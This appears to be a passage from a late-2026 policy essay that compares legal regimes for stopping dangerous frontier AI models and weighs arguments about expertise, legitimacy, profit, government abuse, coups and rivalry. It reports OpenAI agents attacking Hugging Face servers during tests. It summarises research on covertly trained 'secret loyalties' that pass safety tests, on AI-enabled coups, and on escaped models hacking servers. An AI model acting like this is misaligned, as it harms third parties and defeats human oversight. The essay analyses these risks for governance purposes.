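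In California, the company must follow its own framework. If the framework requires better safeguards before the release of a model this good at hacking, launching it anyway could cost up to $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of a year's revenue. If the framework is vague, the company can probably launch the model as long as it publishes a summary of its risk assessment and discloses how much outside evaluators were involved. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so there is no incident to report.

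**The June 2026 order** does not require the company to do anything. The company may ask the government whether the model qualifies for review and may offer officials access, but it would have to postpone the launch to give them more than seven days. After what happened to Fable 5, its lawyers would probably advise contacting the government anyway.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the company falls into the middle tier, so it needs a yearly compliance audit but not a licensed evaluator. According to a summary from Trahan's office, a licensed evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. An ordinary tester has no such duty. The company might have to mention the finding in its next quarterly report on internal risks, but that report could come after the launch. If officials did learn of the problem in time, and judged the danger imminent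 and large enough, the secretary could suspend the model at once. Trahan's revision would add a milder remedy, a binding order to fix the safeguards. If it keeps the July tiers, though, officials might still learn of the problem too late.

Under Anthropic's draft, a registered evaluator that considers the risk imminent has 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell Commerce. That could leave Commerce four days to build its own case and persuade a judge that the model threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. The judge would also have to consider what a delay would cost the company.

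Only China requires an official to approve the launch, but its review focuses on a different danger. The EU's rules fit this danger best, but the AI Office may lack the staff to enforce them in time. In the United States, the main AI-specific legal restraint would be the company's own published promise.

### Expertise and speed

The practical case for leaving decisions with developers is that nobody else understands the models well enough or can act quickly enough. The vice-president, JD Vance, welcomed September's accord as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Joseph Raz made a philosophical version of the case in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), arguing that an authority is legitimate if people who follow its directions act on their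 own reasons better than they would by deciding for themselves, which is why most of us defer to pharmacists.

The best reply is in David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008), which argues that knowing the right answer does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it on others. A surgeon who knows you need an operation must still get your consent. Developers' knowledge is a strong reason to involve them in every test, but the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

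Developers may also know less than this argument assumes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for federal law and found that its most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. This is a problem for any regulator, and also for companies deciding whether their own models are safe.

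The Hugging Face attack is the most relevant case. OpenAI had the staff, the logs and the models, and still took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. A government inspector might have been no quicker, but with no release date to meet, would have had less reason to let the tests resume three days after the models crashed a server.

Officials who already have legal powers have responded fastest, as the Fable 5 shutdown showed. Legislatures should therefore settle early who decides and on what evidence, and let a technical agency update the details.

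### Legitimacy and what the polls measure

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that power over other people needs justifying in three respects: what it is used for, how it is exercised and who exercises it. Meeting this standard takes more than winning an election or working for someone who did.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a good test of the distinction. Hegseth answered to an elected president and was entitled to set military policy. But Judge Lin found that he and his colleagues had skipped required steps and punished the company for its public criticism. Many voters would share Anthropic's aim of keeping Claude away from mass surveillance, but nobody had authorised its managers to make policy for the armed forces. Their lack of authority would have been a serious problem if the company's refusal had decided the matter for the whole country,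 but other developers took the work.

The strongest objection to relying on elected officials is that citizens don't trust them to do this job either. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. Yet 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

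Other polls find even larger majorities for caution, partly because of their wording:

- The Gallup survey that members of Congress cited against pre-emption questioned 3,128 adults in spring 2025. It made them choose between keeping rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, which 80% preferred, and developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules, which 9% preferred.
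- The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for that position.
- In December 2026 Hashim and colleagues highlighted a poll by their own publication, Transformer, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

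Gallup's result is harder to dismiss because its question mentions slower development as a drawback of rules. But someone who picks "rules" over "speed" might want a licensing agency, a yearly audit or stricter privacy law. The surveys are therefore good evidence against leaving developers to regulate themselves, though they offer little support for any particular bill.

### Commercial incentives

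Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, argued in *The Economist* the following year that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to profit. They had unusually direct experience of that pressure. OpenAI's executives reportedly gave in to it in 2026 by putting a release date ahead of employees' warnings about monitoring.

Defenders of the companies can reply that caution can also be profitable. A hospital will not buy a model that breaks into other people's servers, and a developer that causes a disaster could lose everything. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns, and its safety committee has delayed other models. These incentives work best when customers can see the danger and are the ones it would harm. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in those tests, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a more careful supplier.

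The accord of September 2026 will soon provide another test. The White House's AI task force and company leaders have set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, although Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". Six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Public deadlines are an improvement on undated promises, but the accord still lets a company keep the auditors' findings private.

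### Abuse by governments

In *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989), the political theorist Judith Shklar argued that the first task of politics is to protect people from cruelty and abuse by officials, because governments have armies, police and prisons that private bodies lack. On this view, a power to switch off models that millions of people use for work and news should worry anyone, however good the reasons for creating it.

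Anthropic has more reason than any other developer to agree. Within four months the administration tried to cut it off from military contractors and shut down its best product. Hashim thinks these experiences explain the company's draft bill, which he reads as an attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch.

But both episodes happened under existing laws. Congress had not given officials the power to stop dangerous models, so they used statutes about exports and sabotage, which did not require them to show that Claude was unsafe for the public. A law that required written evidence, a deadline and quick review by a judge would give a company more protection than it has now. Such a law has to be the only one officials can use to stop a model, as the FRONTIER Act tries to make it for catastrophic risks, or a hostile official will use an easier one.

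Licensing is harder to protect from abuse than stop orders are. An official who issues a stop order has to act openly and give reasons, but a licensing official who dislikes a company can leave its application unanswered. If Congress passes something like the MONITOR Act, it could reduce this danger by making approval automatic unless officials refuse the application, with reasons, by a fixed date.

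### Power in a few private hands

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and they identify three ways in which these would make a coup easier:

1. **Loyal replacements.** Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. If AI systems do their jobs and obey only the leader, nobody is left to refuse.
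2. **Secret loyalties.** Someone inside a developer could train a model to serve them covertly. The model might pass its tests and go on to run government or military systems.
3. **Exclusive access.** Senior people at a developer or in government could use the strongest model for months before anyone else had anything comparable.

During OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, the staff defeated the board by threatening to leave, which shows how much control of a company can depend on employees' cooperation. A chief executive who used AI for most research and security work would depend much less on that cooperation, and the leading developers are already using models for more of their research.

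One reply is that competition will prevent any one group from getting far enough ahead. The best open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, and several companies are close to the frontier. This provides some protection, but only while the gaps stay small. It also covers only released models, not those developers use internally.

A more troubling reply is that government control could make things worse. Davidson and colleagues list heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters. Nationalisation would put the models, the army and the police under the same person. They recommend dividing control instead. Developers should enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their strongest models with several other parties. Governments should increase oversight of developers, set principles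 for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The Pentagon now buys from several suppliers, which makes it harder for one developer with a secret loyalty to take over military systems. But this offers much less protection against the government itself if every supplier has to accept all lawful uses.

The frontier laws mostly don't cover this danger. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act largely copies, is mainly about weapons and models acting without supervision. A government takeover by a model following its owner's instructions might involve neither. It might also cause no deaths or property damage until it was too late for an official to act.

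### Rivalry between countries

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States needs a healthy lead over China partly for safety, because a country that is only just ahead would risk losing its lead if it slowed down to deal with a problem. This is a better argument than the usual one about winning a race, since it treats the lead as time that can be used for caution.

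Rivalry with China is a strong argument against a long ban by one country, but not against most of the rules in the table. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap even though they need official clearance for public chatbots, which suggests that a country can check products before launch and still compete. Their experience is much weaker evidence about rules on training, because the Measures barely restrict it. Rivalry is also a reason for stricter security at American laboratories, since a lead is worth little if a spy can copy the model weights.

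The best answer to rivalry would be an agreement that binds the rivals, and two proposals in November 2026 moved in that direction. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

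Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Unlike the Paris Call, the UN includes both rivals, but Guterres cannot require countries to act. Trump had already told the UN that he opposed global control of AI, and China has been setting up its own international AI organisation.

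Public trust varies among the governments that might host such a scheme. In a 2025 Pew survey of more than 28,000 people across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

Neither proposal would let anyone outside a country stop a model, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing accepting such outside control soon. Shared incident alerts are a more realistic start. A government can warn others that a model has escaped without revealing how it works. It also has reason to want the same warning in return, since an escaped model can break into servers in any country.
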